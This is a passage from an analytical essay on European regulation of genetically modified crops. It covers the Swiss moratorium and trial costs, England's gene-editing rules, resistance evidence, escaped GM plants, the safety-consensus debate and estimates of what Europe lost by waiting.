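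This was close to the economic case for waiting, in which an authority holds back a product, pays for information and then decides. The programme's main conclusion, reported in 2012, was that GM plants pose a low risk (TagesWoche, *GM plants represent low risk say scientists*). The scientists also found that farmers could keep GM and conventional crops apart at a small extra cost, and they wanted field trials to continue because plants behave differently outdoors than in a greenhouse.

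Parliament has extended the ban four times since the results came out. In 2016 the government proposed confining GM crops to designated areas, according to *Legal bases and requirements*, a page by the federal environment office (BAFU), but Parliament prolonged the ban instead. The 2025 extension was meant to give the government time to write a special law on new breeding techniques. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the government persuaded the lower house to extend the ban to 2030 rather than 2027. The house voted 153 to 42 in favour.

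In the economic model, favourable research findings lead to release, but in Switzerland they did not, probably because voters objected to more than the risks the scientists had measured. Ohne Gentechnik's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering* reports a survey by a platform that Syngenta and Bayer finance, in which 73 per cent of Swiss people rejected GM crops and 79 per cent supported a longer ban. Ohne Gentechnik promotes GM-free food, but the companies behind the survey had no reason to exaggerate public opposition.

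Lifting the moratorium might not have opened the market. Thomas Bernauer, a political scientist at ETH Zurich who worked on the programme, told TagesWoche that denying farm subsidies to growers of GM crops would have the same result as extending the moratorium. Swiss shops sell hardly any GM food, although importing it is legal.

### The cost of a guarded wheat trial

NRP 59 included the best-documented GM field trials in Europe. Researchers from ETH Zurich, the University of Zurich and two stations of Agroscope, the federal farm research institute, planted wheat modified to resist powdery mildew, a fungal disease. They tested whether the resistance seen in the laboratory would hold outdoors, and whether the wheat would yield less or affect other organisms. The sites were Reckenholz, near Zurich, and Pully, near Lausanne. The plots were small. In 2010 the modified wheat at Reckenholz covered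 805 square metres, about three tennis courts, inside a trial area nine times that size.

In June 2008 opponents of GM crops attacked Reckenholz and damaged a major part of the first year's trial. At the time, the site had a single fence, video surveillance, and a guard at night and on weekends. The researchers replaced this with two fences three metres apart, barbed wire, a motion sensor, and a guard with a trained dog around the clock during the growing season. In 2009 and 2010 attackers sprayed herbicide over the fences at Pully but did not damage the wheat.

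Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues (2011) found in *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials* that for every franc spent on research, the trials cost another 78 centimes for security, 31 for biosafety measures such as bird nets and pollen tests, and 17 for government supervision. These extra costs came to 1.26 francs per franc of research, so the trials cost more than twice what they would have without regulation and opposition.

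The accounts also show that the team had to produce its seed in a greenhouse for around €100,000, when growing it in a field without restrictions would have cost about €3,700. Opponents challenged the Pully permit in court and lost, but the ruling came too late for the 2008 season, which delayed the site's start by a year.

The Swiss surcharge would raise the cost of field trials for the invented crop trait used earlier to explain the economics of the gate from €20 million to €45.2 million. Even if approval were certain, the expected return from those trials would be €45 million, so the company would lose money by running them. Trial costs alone can therefore stop a project. The surcharge would probably be proportionally lower for a large company trial, because a guard costs the same whether the plot is 800 square metres or 8,000. But Bernauer and colleagues left out several costs they could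 not measure, including public information events and the damage from the 2008 attack.

They could not separate the costs of regulation from those of opposition. For example, Swiss law requires the exact location of a trial to be public, which helps vandals find it. They had no comparable figures from other countries, though they thought the ratio was almost certainly much lower in China and the United States. They considered further Swiss trials unlikely unless the government set up a permanent protected site. They estimated that fences and electronic surveillance for such a site would cost between €0.73 million and €1.46 million. Agroscope has run one at Reckenholz since 2014, and public research groups can share it.

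Switzerland supports the prediction that public research holds up better than company research when the market is closed, but only because the state chose to fund it. There was little private research to lose. The authorities had already prohibited trials of GM maize and potatoes six years before the moratorium, when Tisher (1999) interviewed the Swiss official responsible for biotechnology in *Biotechnology in Agriculture*. Bernauer and colleagues describe very few Swiss trials before NRP 59, so field research grew under the moratorium. This evidence comes from one country, and the cost figures come from one crop at two sites over three seasons.

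### England's rules for gene-edited plants

England changed its rules in two steps, so trials and sales can be examined separately. When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the EU's GMO law, including the 2018 court ruling on gene editing, so an edited plant needed full consent for a field trial. In 2022 the government removed that requirement for "qualifying higher plants", modified plants whose genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. Developers then only had to notify the agriculture ministry, Defra, but they still could not sell anything (*Guidance for developers notifying under qualifying higher plant notifications*, 2025).

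The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 created a route to market, which opened on 13 November 2025 after detailed regulations were made. A breeder must give at least 20 days' notice before a trial, according to the law firm Finnegan. To sell the plant, the breeder files a marketing notice, a scientific committee reports on it, and the minister confirms that the plant is "precision bred". Food and feed also need authorisation from the Food Standards Agency. *EU's greenlight on the new gene-editing regulation and its implications* (2026), from the British trade-policy research centre CITP, describes two tiers of authorisation, in which foods much like conventional ones skip the agency's risk assessment and those with less well understood traits are assessed case by case.

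Defra's *Genetically modified organisms* logs each application and notification with a reference number, which gives a yearly count:

| Year | GM crop trials, by application for consent | Gene-edited crop trials, by notification |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | – |
| 2017 | 1 | – |
| 2018 | 1 | – |
| 2019 | 4 | – |
| 2020 | 0 | – |
| 2021 | 2 | – |
| 2022 | 2 | 3 |
| 2023 | 1 | 9 |
| 2024 | 0 | 7 |
| 2025 | 0 | 14 |

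The two columns together average about two a year from 2016 to 2021 and nine a year from 2022 to 2025. Some of the increase is relabelling, because researchers had previously tested edited plants under the consent procedure, as Rothamsted did with its camelina in 2018. But consent applications fell by far too little to account for the 33 notifications. Transgenic crops are a rough control group, because they stayed under the old rules but had the same institutes and activists and were also exposed to Brexit. Their trials did not increase.

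England alone had about eight notifications a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with about six trials of edited plants a year across all 27 EU countries since 2016. The comparison somewhat overstates England's lead, because a notification takes little to file and does not prove that anyone planted the crop. Testbiotech complains that the public can now find out very little about English trials. Stefan Jansson, a plant scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, told Chemistry World that European industry could not plan for the EU market and, "more importantly", could not do field experiments.

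All 33 English notifications were made before the market opened or within weeks of its opening. Easier trial rules alone therefore seem to have increased the number of trials, though some breeders may have been preparing for sales they expected after the 2023 Act. This supports the view that strict trial rules, as well as the closed market, held back public researchers in the EU.

### Companies and money in England

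Companies became more visible after the market opened. From 2016 to 2021, every applicant for a GM crop trial was a research institute or university. Wild Bioscience, a small Oxford company, applied in 2022. By early September 2026, that year's release notices had reached number ten. Rothamsted filed at least four of them, including one for oilseed rape with larger seeds (Rothamsted Research, 2026, *Precision breeding release notice*). At least two came from companies. UK SeedsCo lists the American seed company Corteva as its partner in a soybean trial (UK SeedsCo, 2026, *Precision breeding release notice*), and Cibus, which is testing oilseed rape, gives a San Diego address (Cibus, 2026, *Precision breeding organism release notice*).

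The first plants have also passed the first step to market. On 27 February 2026 the minister confirmed that a Rothamsted barley was precision bred, in Defra's *Precision bred confirmation letter PBM 25 HOVU 001*. Scientists edited it to improve livestock feed and reduce methane emissions, and farmers are now testing it, according to Farmers Weekly's *Gene editing gathers momentum with field trials and new approval*. In June Defra confirmed a second Rothamsted plant and one from BioPotatoes, a company in Norwich. In July it confirmed plants from the John Innes Centre, a public institute, and from Simplot, an American food company. Two of the first five confirmations went to companies.

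As of spring 2026, no precision-bred crop had yet received the authorisation it needed for sale, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *United Kingdom*. Before the regulations were finished, Nigel Halford, a scientist at Rothamsted, had warned that foods from edited crops could take several years to become generally available.

The evidence on investment is weaker than the evidence on trials. Foodservice Footprint's *Funds flow back to gene editing tech* reports renewed interest from investors, but nobody appears to have published yearly figures for private investment before and after the change. Figures for public funding are easier to find. *UK vows to protect agri-tech regulatory freedom under EU food deal* (Morrison, 2026) describes a £123 million government programme for many kinds of farm technology. A company that comes to England now may be attracted by the rules, the subsidies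 or the strength of institutes such as Rothamsted, and the trial notices do not show which.

The new market is also small and may not last in its present form. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have kept the older rules, which Halford called an issue for breeders. A UK-EU agreement on food and plant rules will apply from 1 March 2028, according to *UK-EU SPS agreement information for businesses*. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK-EU Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) agreement*, Denis Murphy of the University of South Wales explains that England keeps its own system until July 2028 and that companies can sell precision-bred products under it until October 2029. After that, many English plants would probably qualify for the EU's category 1. But category 1 has numerical limits, while English rules require only that the changes could have come from traditional processes,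 so some plants that are legal in England may not qualify.

A court ruling has added to the doubt. In a case that the campaign group Beyond GM helped bring, a High Court judge found in June 2026 that officials had wrongly advised ministers about their powers to require labels and traceability for edited food (Case, 2026, *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*). A hearing on remedies, which could force changes to the regulations, was due in November (Case, 2026, *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*).

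The evidence from England so far supports the prediction that companies respond to the prospect of sales, since foreign seed companies have started to appear. But it consists of a handful of notices from one country in a single year, and that country had also just left the EU and begun subsidising farm technology.

### Medicines from modified organisms

Medical biotechnology can be compared with crop biotechnology within the EU. Laboratories in both fields use the same genetic methods and follow the same contained-use rules. A company that makes insulin in modified bacteria needs permission for the factory, as Hoechst did in Frankfurt, but the medicine itself is a purified protein, not a living organism. The European Medicines Agency assesses the medicine for the whole EU.

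The legal steps for approving a medicine are much like those for GM food, but governments rarely resist a favourable opinion on a medicine, and the Commission almost always follows the European Medicines Agency. A company with good evidence can therefore expect to sell its product.

Production has done well under this system. Frankfurt still produces insulin from modified bacteria, and the Danish company Novo Nordisk, which uses modified yeast, became one of the world's largest insulin makers. In 2012 the EU approved Glybera, the first gene therapy to reach the market in a Western country. Research followed a similar pattern in the 1990s, when plant biotechnology's share of European publications fell but that of the medical sub-fields did not. Europe's weak showing in medical CRISPR patents does not fit this pattern.

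Some medical products do contain live modified organisms, and these are a fairer comparison with crops. Gene therapies and live vaccines can spread from a patient, so regulators require an environmental risk assessment, as they do for a crop. RIVM (2017), the Dutch public health institute, commissioned a report that examines the two together and identifies where assessors still lack good data. In the United Kingdom, medical releases and crop trials go through the same consent procedure, and Defra's log lists both. From 2016 to 2025 there were about ten medical applications, three of them from companies (two from ILiAD Biotechnologies and one from Sanofi Pasteur), and about fourteen crop applications, one of them from a company. These numbers are too small to prove much, but at least some companies will go through the procedure when they can expect a market afterwards.

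European governments have also relaxed the rules for medicines when delays affected them directly. In July 2020 the EU suspended its GMO rules requiring environmental assessment and regulatory consent for clinical trials of Covid-19 treatments and vaccines, because the procedures differed between countries and took too long. The EU did not adopt a comparable relaxation for trials of edited plants until 2026.

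Medicines differ from crops in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of market access. A patient can feel the benefit of insulin, while the gain from insect-resistant maize goes mainly to farmers and seed companies. Health insurers pay high prices for new drugs, which helps developers bear the risk of an uncertain approval. Crops, unlike drugs, are also planted next to neighbours' fields. Swiss voters also treated the two differently. In 1998 they rejected an initiative that would have banned transgenic animals and the release of GMOs, and in 2005 they accepted the moratorium on GM farming. Franz Xaver Perrez, then a legal adviser to the Swiss government, described the country's gene law as the product of a broad public debate in a place with both European environmental sensibilities and a strong pharmaceutical industry.

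Drug companies also face stricter testing than seed companies in many respects, yet they keep doing research. The economic models of approval predict this where good results can lead to a sale. Plants modified to produce medicines are a useful check on the comparison, because they had a medical purpose but were regulated as crops. European laboratories worked on them, but few reached a field trial.

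## Whether the gate reduced risk

People who say that Europe's rules slowed the risks of GM crops may mean that the rules prevented harm or only postponed it. Critics add that the rules left other countries to take the risks of growing crops that Europeans kept buying. Defenders reply that the delay gave scientists time to find out how dangerous the crops were, though this helped only if the research was done and officials acted on it. All four claims depend on what happened in countries that let farmers plant the crops.

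### What happened where farmers planted GM crops

Farmers harvested GM crops on about 205 million hectares in 2024, according to *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026). Nearly all of these crops tolerate a herbicide, make their own insecticide, or both. The insecticidal ones are called Bt crops, after *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the bacterium that supplied the genes. *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024), a review by economists and ecologists, regards direct harm to people who eat GM crops as negligible. The problems it describes come mostly from changes in how farmers work.

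The best-documented problem is resistant weeds. Most herbicide-tolerant crops survive glyphosate, which kills almost any other plant, so a farmer can spray a whole field after the crop has come up. Any weed that survives then has little competition and sets seed. *Thirty years of glyphosate‐resistant crops and weeds* (Alcántara‐de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) lists 62 weed species in 31 countries that had evolved resistance by September 2025. About 190 of the 386 reported cases are in the United States. Until 2003, one more species became resistant about every two years, and from 2004 to 2019 about three did each year. The rate has since fallen, probably because most species capable of evolving resistance already have.

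Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerate other herbicides, such as dicamba. Dicamba evaporates easily and can drift onto neighbouring fields, where it damages crops that do not tolerate it. Noack and colleagues cite evidence that this drift speeds up adoption of the tolerant seed, since neighbours can avoid the damage by buying it. Spraying several herbicides has not ended weed resistance. In 117 of the 386 cases, the weeds also resisted at least one other type of herbicide.

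Insects have adapted too, though less uniformly. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) examines 73 cases, each the response of one pest in one country to one Bt toxin. By 2020, resistance had made the crop less effective in the field in 26 cases, up from three in 2005. In 30 cases the pest had not become less vulnerable to the toxin, and in 17 it had begun to but was not yet doing more damage. Resistance evolves more slowly where farmers plant plenty of non-Bt maize or cotton nearby. Susceptible insects survive on these plots, called refuges, and mate with the rare resistant ones, so most of the offspring still die on the Bt crop.

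Bt crops have reduced insecticide spraying. Brookes, who runs a British consultancy, estimates that GM crops cut pesticide use by 867 million kilograms between 1996 and 2024, or 6.5 per cent, and that Bt cotton alone accounts for almost half of the reduction. On an index that weights each chemical by its hazards, the reduction is 15.3 per cent. Both figures depend on an estimate of what farmers would have sprayed on conventional crops, because few countries survey pesticide use and even the American surveys do not cover every crop each year. Brookes also acknowledges that a good score on one hazard can hide a bad score on another in the index.

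Herbicides are harder to assess. Noack and colleagues conclude that herbicide-tolerant crops either left total pesticide use about the same or raised the quantity of herbicide substantially. But quantity is a crude measure, because glyphosate may replace something more toxic or less toxic. The total also sometimes rises because farmers are cropping more land. In *Rate of herbicide resistant weed development*, Sutherland, Gleim and colleagues (2025) found that total herbicide use on the Canadian Prairies had gone up while the amount per hectare had gone down. Many farmers there no longer ploughed to control weeds or left fields empty for a season.

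The most cited figures on yield come from a 2014 analysis by the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, who pooled farm surveys and field trials from around the world. They found that GM crops raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, as Han (2026) summarises in *GM Crops and Trade Policies*. These averages combine very different places. Poor cotton farmers in a hot country lose far more to insects than maize farmers in Illinois, so they gain more from a plant that kills insects. Comparisons between farms can also mislead if better farmers are the first to buy the new seed.

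Hansen and Wingender (2022), in *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, use national yields instead of comparing farms. They compare crops that have GM varieties with crops that do not, in countries that allow them and countries that ban them, before and after approval. Yields rose, especially for cotton and in poor, warm countries. In countries with a climate and income like those of the United States, they found no effect on maize or soybean yields. Their method has its own bias. Noack and colleagues point out that larger GM harvests lower world prices, which may lead farmers elsewhere to spend less on their crops. Yields in the comparison countries would then fall, making the GM gains look too large.

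### Which of these harms Europe escaped

European farmers did not come to rely on glyphosate in GM soybeans, maize and cotton, the three crops that account for about half of the reported situations in which weeds resisted it. They also avoided dicamba-tolerant crops and the herbicide drift that came with them. The closed market is probably the reason, because farmers might otherwise have adopted GM crops as Romanian farmers did. They began planting herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1999, and by the end of 2006 GM seed covered 80 per cent of Romania's soybean crop. They had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007.

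The rules restricted the crops but not the herbicide. European farmers spray glyphosate on 30 to 50 per cent of agricultural land, for example to clear fields before sowing, and it makes up about a third of all herbicide use. Spain, which has no glyphosate-tolerant crops, was the first country to report resistance in four weed species and accounts for about 3 per cent of all cases worldwide. Nearly a fifth of the situations in which resistance has appeared involve vineyards, olive groves and other perennial crops, where growers spray glyphosate without any GM plant. The first resistant weed on record, a ryegrass found in Australia in 1996, also did not arise from GM crops. The gate therefore slowed resistance in Europe without stopping it. Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues add that contaminated seed and grain can carry resistant weeds from one region to another.

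By keeping out Bt crops, Europe avoided most of the resistant insects but also missed the reduction in insecticide use. That loss was smaller than the worldwide figures suggest, because the largest reductions came from cotton, which in the EU grows mainly in Greece and Spain. Keeping out genetically modified crops probably helped European farmers with weeds but hurt them with insects, at least in areas where caterpillars attack maize.

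### Insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal

MON 810 maize is the only GM crop that European farmers have grown for long enough to leave a record. It kills the stalk-tunnelling caterpillars of two moths, the European and Mediterranean corn borers. In 2024 farmers planted 69,411 hectares in Spain and 906 in Portugal, 46 per cent more than the year before. Monsanto's European subsidiary, which holds the approval, reports on the crop every year, and EFSA reviews the report. The latest review is *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026).

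The review found no evidence that growing the maize unexpectedly harmed people, animals or the environment in 2024. More than two decades of cultivation have also produced no evidence of unexpected environmental damage. EFSA now thinks the company could stop sending farmers a general questionnaire and rely on a better complaints system and yearly searches of the scientific literature.

The review is less reassuring about resistance, which was widely expected to be the main risk. Farmers who plant more than five hectares of MON 810 must plant a refuge. In a survey of 250 Spanish growers, 196 had done so, 46 were exempt because they grew too little, and eight had broken the rule. EFSA reports 96.8 per cent compliance among the larger growers, but that figure includes the exempt farmers. Without them, the rate is 196 out of 204, or 96.1 per cent. Many small fields close together can also add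 up to a large area with no refuge, and nobody yet knows how often this happens.

To test for resistance, the company collects caterpillars from ordinary maize near the Bt fields, breeds them, and feeds their young a dose of the toxin that should stop more than 99 per cent from moulting to the next stage of growth. In 2024 the dose met that standard for the European corn borer. It fell short for the Mediterranean corn borer in all three areas tested, stopping 96.8 per cent from moulting in Huesca, 97.5 in Navarra and 91.8 in Girona. The figure in Girona, where farmers had reported unexpected damage to Bt maize in 2021, had already fallen from 95.7 per cent in 2022 to 93.1 in 2023.

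Monsanto saw no sign that resistance was evolving, because the figures for the whole region showed no trend between 2016 and 2024 and mostly fell within their usual range. EFSA disagreed and wants each area judged separately against the 99 per cent standard, since resistance can start in one place and a regional average can hide it. It also distrusts the laboratory insects Monsanto uses for comparison, which the company has had to replace repeatedly because of disease and inconsistent results. Two caterpillars from one Girona breeding cage grew further than they should have on Bt leaves, and the offspring of their siblings also showed reduced sensitivity. An infection then killed the colony before anyone could settle the question. EFSA concludes that resistance may be evolving in Girona.

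The monitoring is too weak to catch resistance early. EFSA wants a test that can detect a resistant version of a gene once it makes up 3 per cent of that gene's copies in the population. For the European corn borer, the company needed about 1,000 caterpillars but collected 458 and raised 166 to adulthood, which gave a detection limit of 7.8 per cent at best. Many of its tests also lacked untreated insects for comparison. Farmers' complaints are a weak safeguard too. None of the 436 recorded in 2024 concerned the crop's resistance to insects, but 86 per cent of the Spanish farmers who reported heavy borer damage could not tell the two borer species apart.

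Two environmental worries remain unresolved. Bt maize pollen carries the toxin and might harm rare butterflies and moths near the fields, but Spain has no legal minimum distance between Bt maize and protected areas, and the company supplied no information on whether farmers kept one. Teosinte, a wild relative of maize, also grows as a weed in some Spanish maize fields and could in principle acquire the insecticide gene. Spanish authorities have found no hybrids with MON 810 in the field, and EFSA considers the risk negligible.

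### Risks that moved abroad

Europe continued to import GM feed, so the gate kept out only the risks of growing GM crops, which stay in the country that grows them. Hansen and Wingender found evidence that countries growing GM crops export much of the resulting surplus to countries that ban planting but allow imports. Some of Europe's pig feed may therefore come from Brazilian farmers who are dealing with resistant weeds.

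Europe's soybean imports from Brazil do not show that the gate moved the risk there, because Europe has never grown enough soybeans to feed its animals and would have bought them from the Americas under any planting rules. The argument that the gate moved risk abroad is stronger for maize and oilseed rape, which Europe grows on a large scale. If the ban made European harvests smaller, farmers elsewhere had a reason to plant more. The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends on how much genetically modified crops raise yields, and the evidence that they do so in rich, cool countries is weak.

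Land clearing could be a more serious harm than weeds. Noack and colleagues cite a study of Brazil in which deforestation rose in the areas where GM crops raised productivity most, because growing crops there had become more profitable. But larger harvests also lower world prices, which discourages clearing elsewhere. Nobody has measured both effects together, so it is unknown whether GM crops have increased or reduced deforestation overall.

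### Unapproved plants that arrived anyway

Some GM plants reached Europe without approval. LL601, a herbicide-tolerant rice, was field-tested in the United States between 1998 and 2001, but its developer, Aventis CropScience, never marketed it. In August 2006, after Bayer had bought the company, the American government announced that traces had been found in the country's commercial long-grain rice. European authorities then found LL601 in imported rice and required shipments to carry proof that they were free of it. American investigators never established how LL601 had entered the seed supply. *The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments* (Favaratto, Gleim and Smyth, 2026) cites the episode as a reason to assess the risks even of plants that nobody intends to release.

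The second case began in 2015, when the plant scientist Teemu Teeri noticed orange petunias in a planter outside the railway station in Helsinki. Petunias do not naturally make the orange pigment, but in the 1980s scientists at the Max Planck institute in Cologne had given them a maize gene that let them do so. In 1990 the scientists planted about 30,000 of these petunias in Germany's first outdoor trial of GM plants. Teeri's laboratory found foreign DNA in the orange petunias, and in April 2017 the Finnish authorities asked sellers to withdraw them. Tests soon found GM petunias in other European countries and in the United States. Breeders had apparently used the plants for years without knowing they were genetically modified.

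Both plants came from research, and the gate did nothing about material that leaked from a trial into a breeder's stock. A passer-by with the right training spotted the petunias, which official controls had missed. Neither plant is known to have hurt anyone, and petunias do not survive most European winters, but a more harmful plant could have escaped the same way.

Oilseed rape escapes more easily, because its small seeds fall from lorries and railway wagons, lie dormant in the soil for years, and grow into plants that can cross with wild relatives. Between 2011 and 2013 Swiss researchers found herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape growing along railway lines and around the Rhine port at Basel, although Switzerland allowed no one to grow or import it. The most likely source was stray seed in wheat from Canada, where most oilseed rape is GM. The plants have an advantage on railway tracks, where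 operators spray glyphosate, but little or none elsewhere. Banning both the planting and import of the crop did not keep it out completely, so the EU, which imports GM oilseed rape, should expect some to grow wild.

### What scientists learned during the delay

Europe spent more than 300 million euros researching whether GMOs were dangerous, according to Smyth and colleagues. They quote the European Commission's conclusion from more than 130 research projects, run by over 500 independent groups over 25 years, that GMOs are "not per se more risky than e.g. conventional plant breeding technologies". This conclusion is about the technique, so a particular GM plant could still be harmful, just as a conventionally bred potato can be poisonous.

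The most thorough review is the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). It found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, though it called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. It also compared trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease, autism and food allergies in North America, where people had eaten GM foods since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no difference that GM food could explain. Europe's caution had created a useful but imperfect comparison group. Many Europeans ate meat from animals raised on GM feed, and a small effect would not show up in national statistics.

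Favaratto and colleagues go further and argue that most new assessments are a waste of money. They count about 4,400 risk assessments in more than 70 countries and report that none found a GM crop riskier than its conventional equivalent. But they counted approvals, so the total leaves out any assessment that found a problem and led a country to refuse the crop or a company to withdraw it. Many of the assessments also concern the same plant and use the same company data, so there were far fewer than 4,400 independent tests. The count is useful evidence that regulators agreed about the crops they approved, but it provides little evidence of how often assessment detects a risky crop.

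The best-known dissent came in 2015 from the ecologist Angelika Hilbeck and co-authors, in a statement that about 300 researchers had signed. They argued that the published results were too few and too contradictory to support a claim of consensus either way, that companies had paid for much of the research, and that seed companies could restrict independent scientists' use of their material. They did not claim that GMOs were unsafe, but they noted that international guidelines call for each GMO to be assessed separately, which would be surprising if everyone agreed that all of them were safe.

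Critics answered that the contradictory results mostly came from poor statistics. In 2016 Alexander Panchin and Alexander Tuzhikov re-examined several studies often cited as evidence of harm. A feeding study may compare a hundred measurements between two groups of rats, and with the usual threshold about five will show a significant difference by chance alone. After correcting for this, Panchin and Tuzhikov found no evidence of harm. Their correction does not address the complaint about access and funding, which concerns studies that nobody carried out.

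Counting papers has not done much to settle the matter. The Cornell Alliance for Science, a group that promotes agricultural biotechnology, asked volunteers to classify more than 12,000 abstracts by whether they supported the consensus on GM food safety. Antoniou and Robinson (2017), in *Cornell Alliance for Science Evaluation of Consensus on Genetically Modified Food Safety*, objected that abstracts leave out much of what readers need to judge a study, and that the collection was not clearly limited to studies designed to test safety. Robinson works for the campaign site GMWatch, but the objections are sound.

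Much of the disagreement disappears when the claims are stated narrowly. The large reviews conclude that the GM crops people have grown and eaten so far are about as safe as conventional ones, and the dissenters object to extending this conclusion to GMOs in general. According to *Could global norms enable definition of sustainable farming systems*, the World Health Organization likewise found no confirmed health hazards in GM foods on the market but warned against extrapolating too far. On that reading, the evidence supports approving crops like those already in use, but still checking a plant with a new kind of protein.

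### Whether the findings changed any approval

Hardly any of this research affected what European farmers could plant. Smyth and colleagues count only one cultivation approval since 2003, for the short-lived Amflora potato. Most of the national bans on MON 810 came after Spain had grown it for years without serious trouble. Under the 2015 opt-out law, evidence of safety could no longer overturn a ban.

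The research gave the Commission a defensible reason to approve imports when the member states deadlocked, but it does not seem to have changed many governments' votes.

The 2026 regulation on new genomic techniques is a better example of learning. Smyth and colleagues report EFSA's conclusion that edited plants posed no different hazards from conventionally bred ones, and the exemption for category 1 plants fits that conclusion. The exclusion of herbicide-tolerant plants reflects experience with resistant weeds. Legislators in 1999 could not have made that exclusion with much confidence, because most of those weeds had not yet appeared. However, the experience came mainly from farms in the Americas, and legislators applied it to a different technology 27 years after the ministers' statements.

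### The estimate of 33 million tonnes

If GM crops have done little harm, we should also ask what Europe lost by not growing them. The most quoted figure comes from Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim, who estimated in 2022 that growing GM crops in the EU would avoid 33 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. They explain the calculation in *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours technological solutions to environmental problems.

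They considered maize, soybean, cotton, oilseed rape and sugar beet. They assumed that European farmers would use GM seed in about the same proportions as American farmers did in 2017. They also assumed that insect resistance would raise yields by 9.7 per cent and herbicide tolerance by 6.5 per cent, the averages for industrialised countries in an earlier analysis. The extra harvest would let farmers elsewhere grow less, and they used a calculator developed by Timothy Searchinger and colleagues to estimate how much carbon would stay in forests and soils as a result. Maize accounts for 21 million tonnes of the total, oilseed rape for 9 million, and the other three crops together for about 3 million.

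Kovak and colleagues say that the saving of 33 million tonnes is equivalent to 7.5 per cent of the EU's agricultural emissions. Most of it would come from land that farmers in other countries did not clear, so the EU's own farm emissions would change much less. People often misread the figure as a 7.5 per cent cut in those emissions. Smyth and colleagues make this mistake when they write that European agriculture itself releases the additional 33 million tonnes.

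The yield assumption is the weakest part of the estimate. Hansen and Wingender found no effect on maize yields in countries with a climate and income like those of the United States, and Noack and colleagues report that they found none for rapeseed either. If Europe resembles those countries, the 30 million tonnes from maize and rapeseed mostly disappear. National data are noisy, though, so an effect of a few per cent could easily go undetected. Growers in north-east Spain plant MON 810 on about 60 per cent of their maize land, which they would be unlikely to do if it didn't benefit them. The gain is probably real where corn borers are common and close to zero elsewhere, but the estimate applies an average gain to the whole EU.

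The estimate also assumes that each extra tonne harvested in Europe replaces a tonne grown elsewhere. Kovak and colleagues concede that this probably overstates the benefit, because lower prices lead people to use more, for instance by feeding more animals. If only half of the extra harvest replaced other production, the saving would fall by roughly half. They believe the estimate is still too low overall, because it omits the GM planting that European approval would encourage in other countries. They give no figure for that effect, so their claim that it outweighs the overstatement is a guess.

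Other estimates of the loss depend less on assumptions about distant forests. Australia approved GM oilseed rape in 2004, but several of its states kept bans for years. According to a comparison with western Canada cited by Smyth and colleagues, the delay cost Australian farmers 485 million Australian dollars up to 2014 and led them to use 6.5 million kilograms more pesticide and 8.7 million litres more diesel. The additional tractor work emitted only 24,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas over the decade. Brookes (2022), in *Genetically Modified (GM) Crop Use 1996–2020*, puts the greenhouse gas saving from reduced fuel use and ploughing on all the world's GM cropland at 23.6 million tonnes in 2020. The larger European figure therefore rests almost entirely on the assumptions about yield and land.

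Europe's caution may have done the most economic harm outside Europe. Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM crops added 39 billion dollars to the value of world farm output in 2019, and that lifting every ban on planting would have added another 69 billion, with African countries gaining the most. Many African governments ban the crops partly to protect their exports to Europe. The share of the 69 billion due to Europe's rules is unknown, since these governments also faced pressure from their own campaigners and voters, but it is probably more than Europe's farmers lost.

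### Whether the caution was wrong when Europe chose it

The harms that European governments feared have mostly not appeared, but this alone does not show that they were wrong to wait. Insuring a house against fire is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. The decision to wait should be judged by what officials could have known in 1998 and 1999, when farmers had been growing GM crops on a large scale for only two or three years.

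Some confident predictions of the time were wrong. In the 1990s several scientists thought weeds were very unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate. It had been on sale for more than twenty years without a reported case, and inducing mutations in a small laboratory plant had produced no resistant specimens. Monsanto's scientists reasoned that a weed would need several mutations at once. Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues call the reliance on one laboratory plant naive, and point out that weeds can also build up resistance gradually from several weak defences. Researchers reported the first resistant weed in 1996, the year Monsanto published its prediction. An official who doubted the experts' assurances about GM crops in 1998 therefore had some reason to, even though the experts were right about food safety.

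However, officials need to justify caution again as evidence comes in. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials in 1998 saw a 5 per cent chance that a crop would do lasting damage equal to 400 times its yearly benefit. Suppose also that if the danger was real, each year of planting in other countries had a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Waiting a year gives up one year's benefit. It prevents the damage only if the danger is real and is discovered that year, which has a probability of 0.5 per cent, so the expected saving is two years' benefit and waiting is worthwhile. Each year of planting abroad without harm makes the danger less likely. After seven such years the chance has fallen below 2.5 per cent and the expected saving is less than one year's benefit, so officials should approve the crop. After ten years the chance is about 1.8 per cent and the expected saving about 0.7 years'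 benefit.

The year in which waiting stops being worthwhile depends on the figures. If the danger were twice as large, that year would come about seven years later. But whatever the size of the danger, if foreign harvests could reveal it, the case for waiting gets weaker as those harvests accumulate. A government that still gave the same reasons in 2015 as in 1999 needed to explain why the evidence from abroad did not apply. It could have done so for sugar beet, because wild beet grows on European coasts. Doing so was much harder for maize, which has no wild relatives native to Europe. Spanish farmers had also been growing MON 810 maize for more than a decade by then.

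## What the trade record shows

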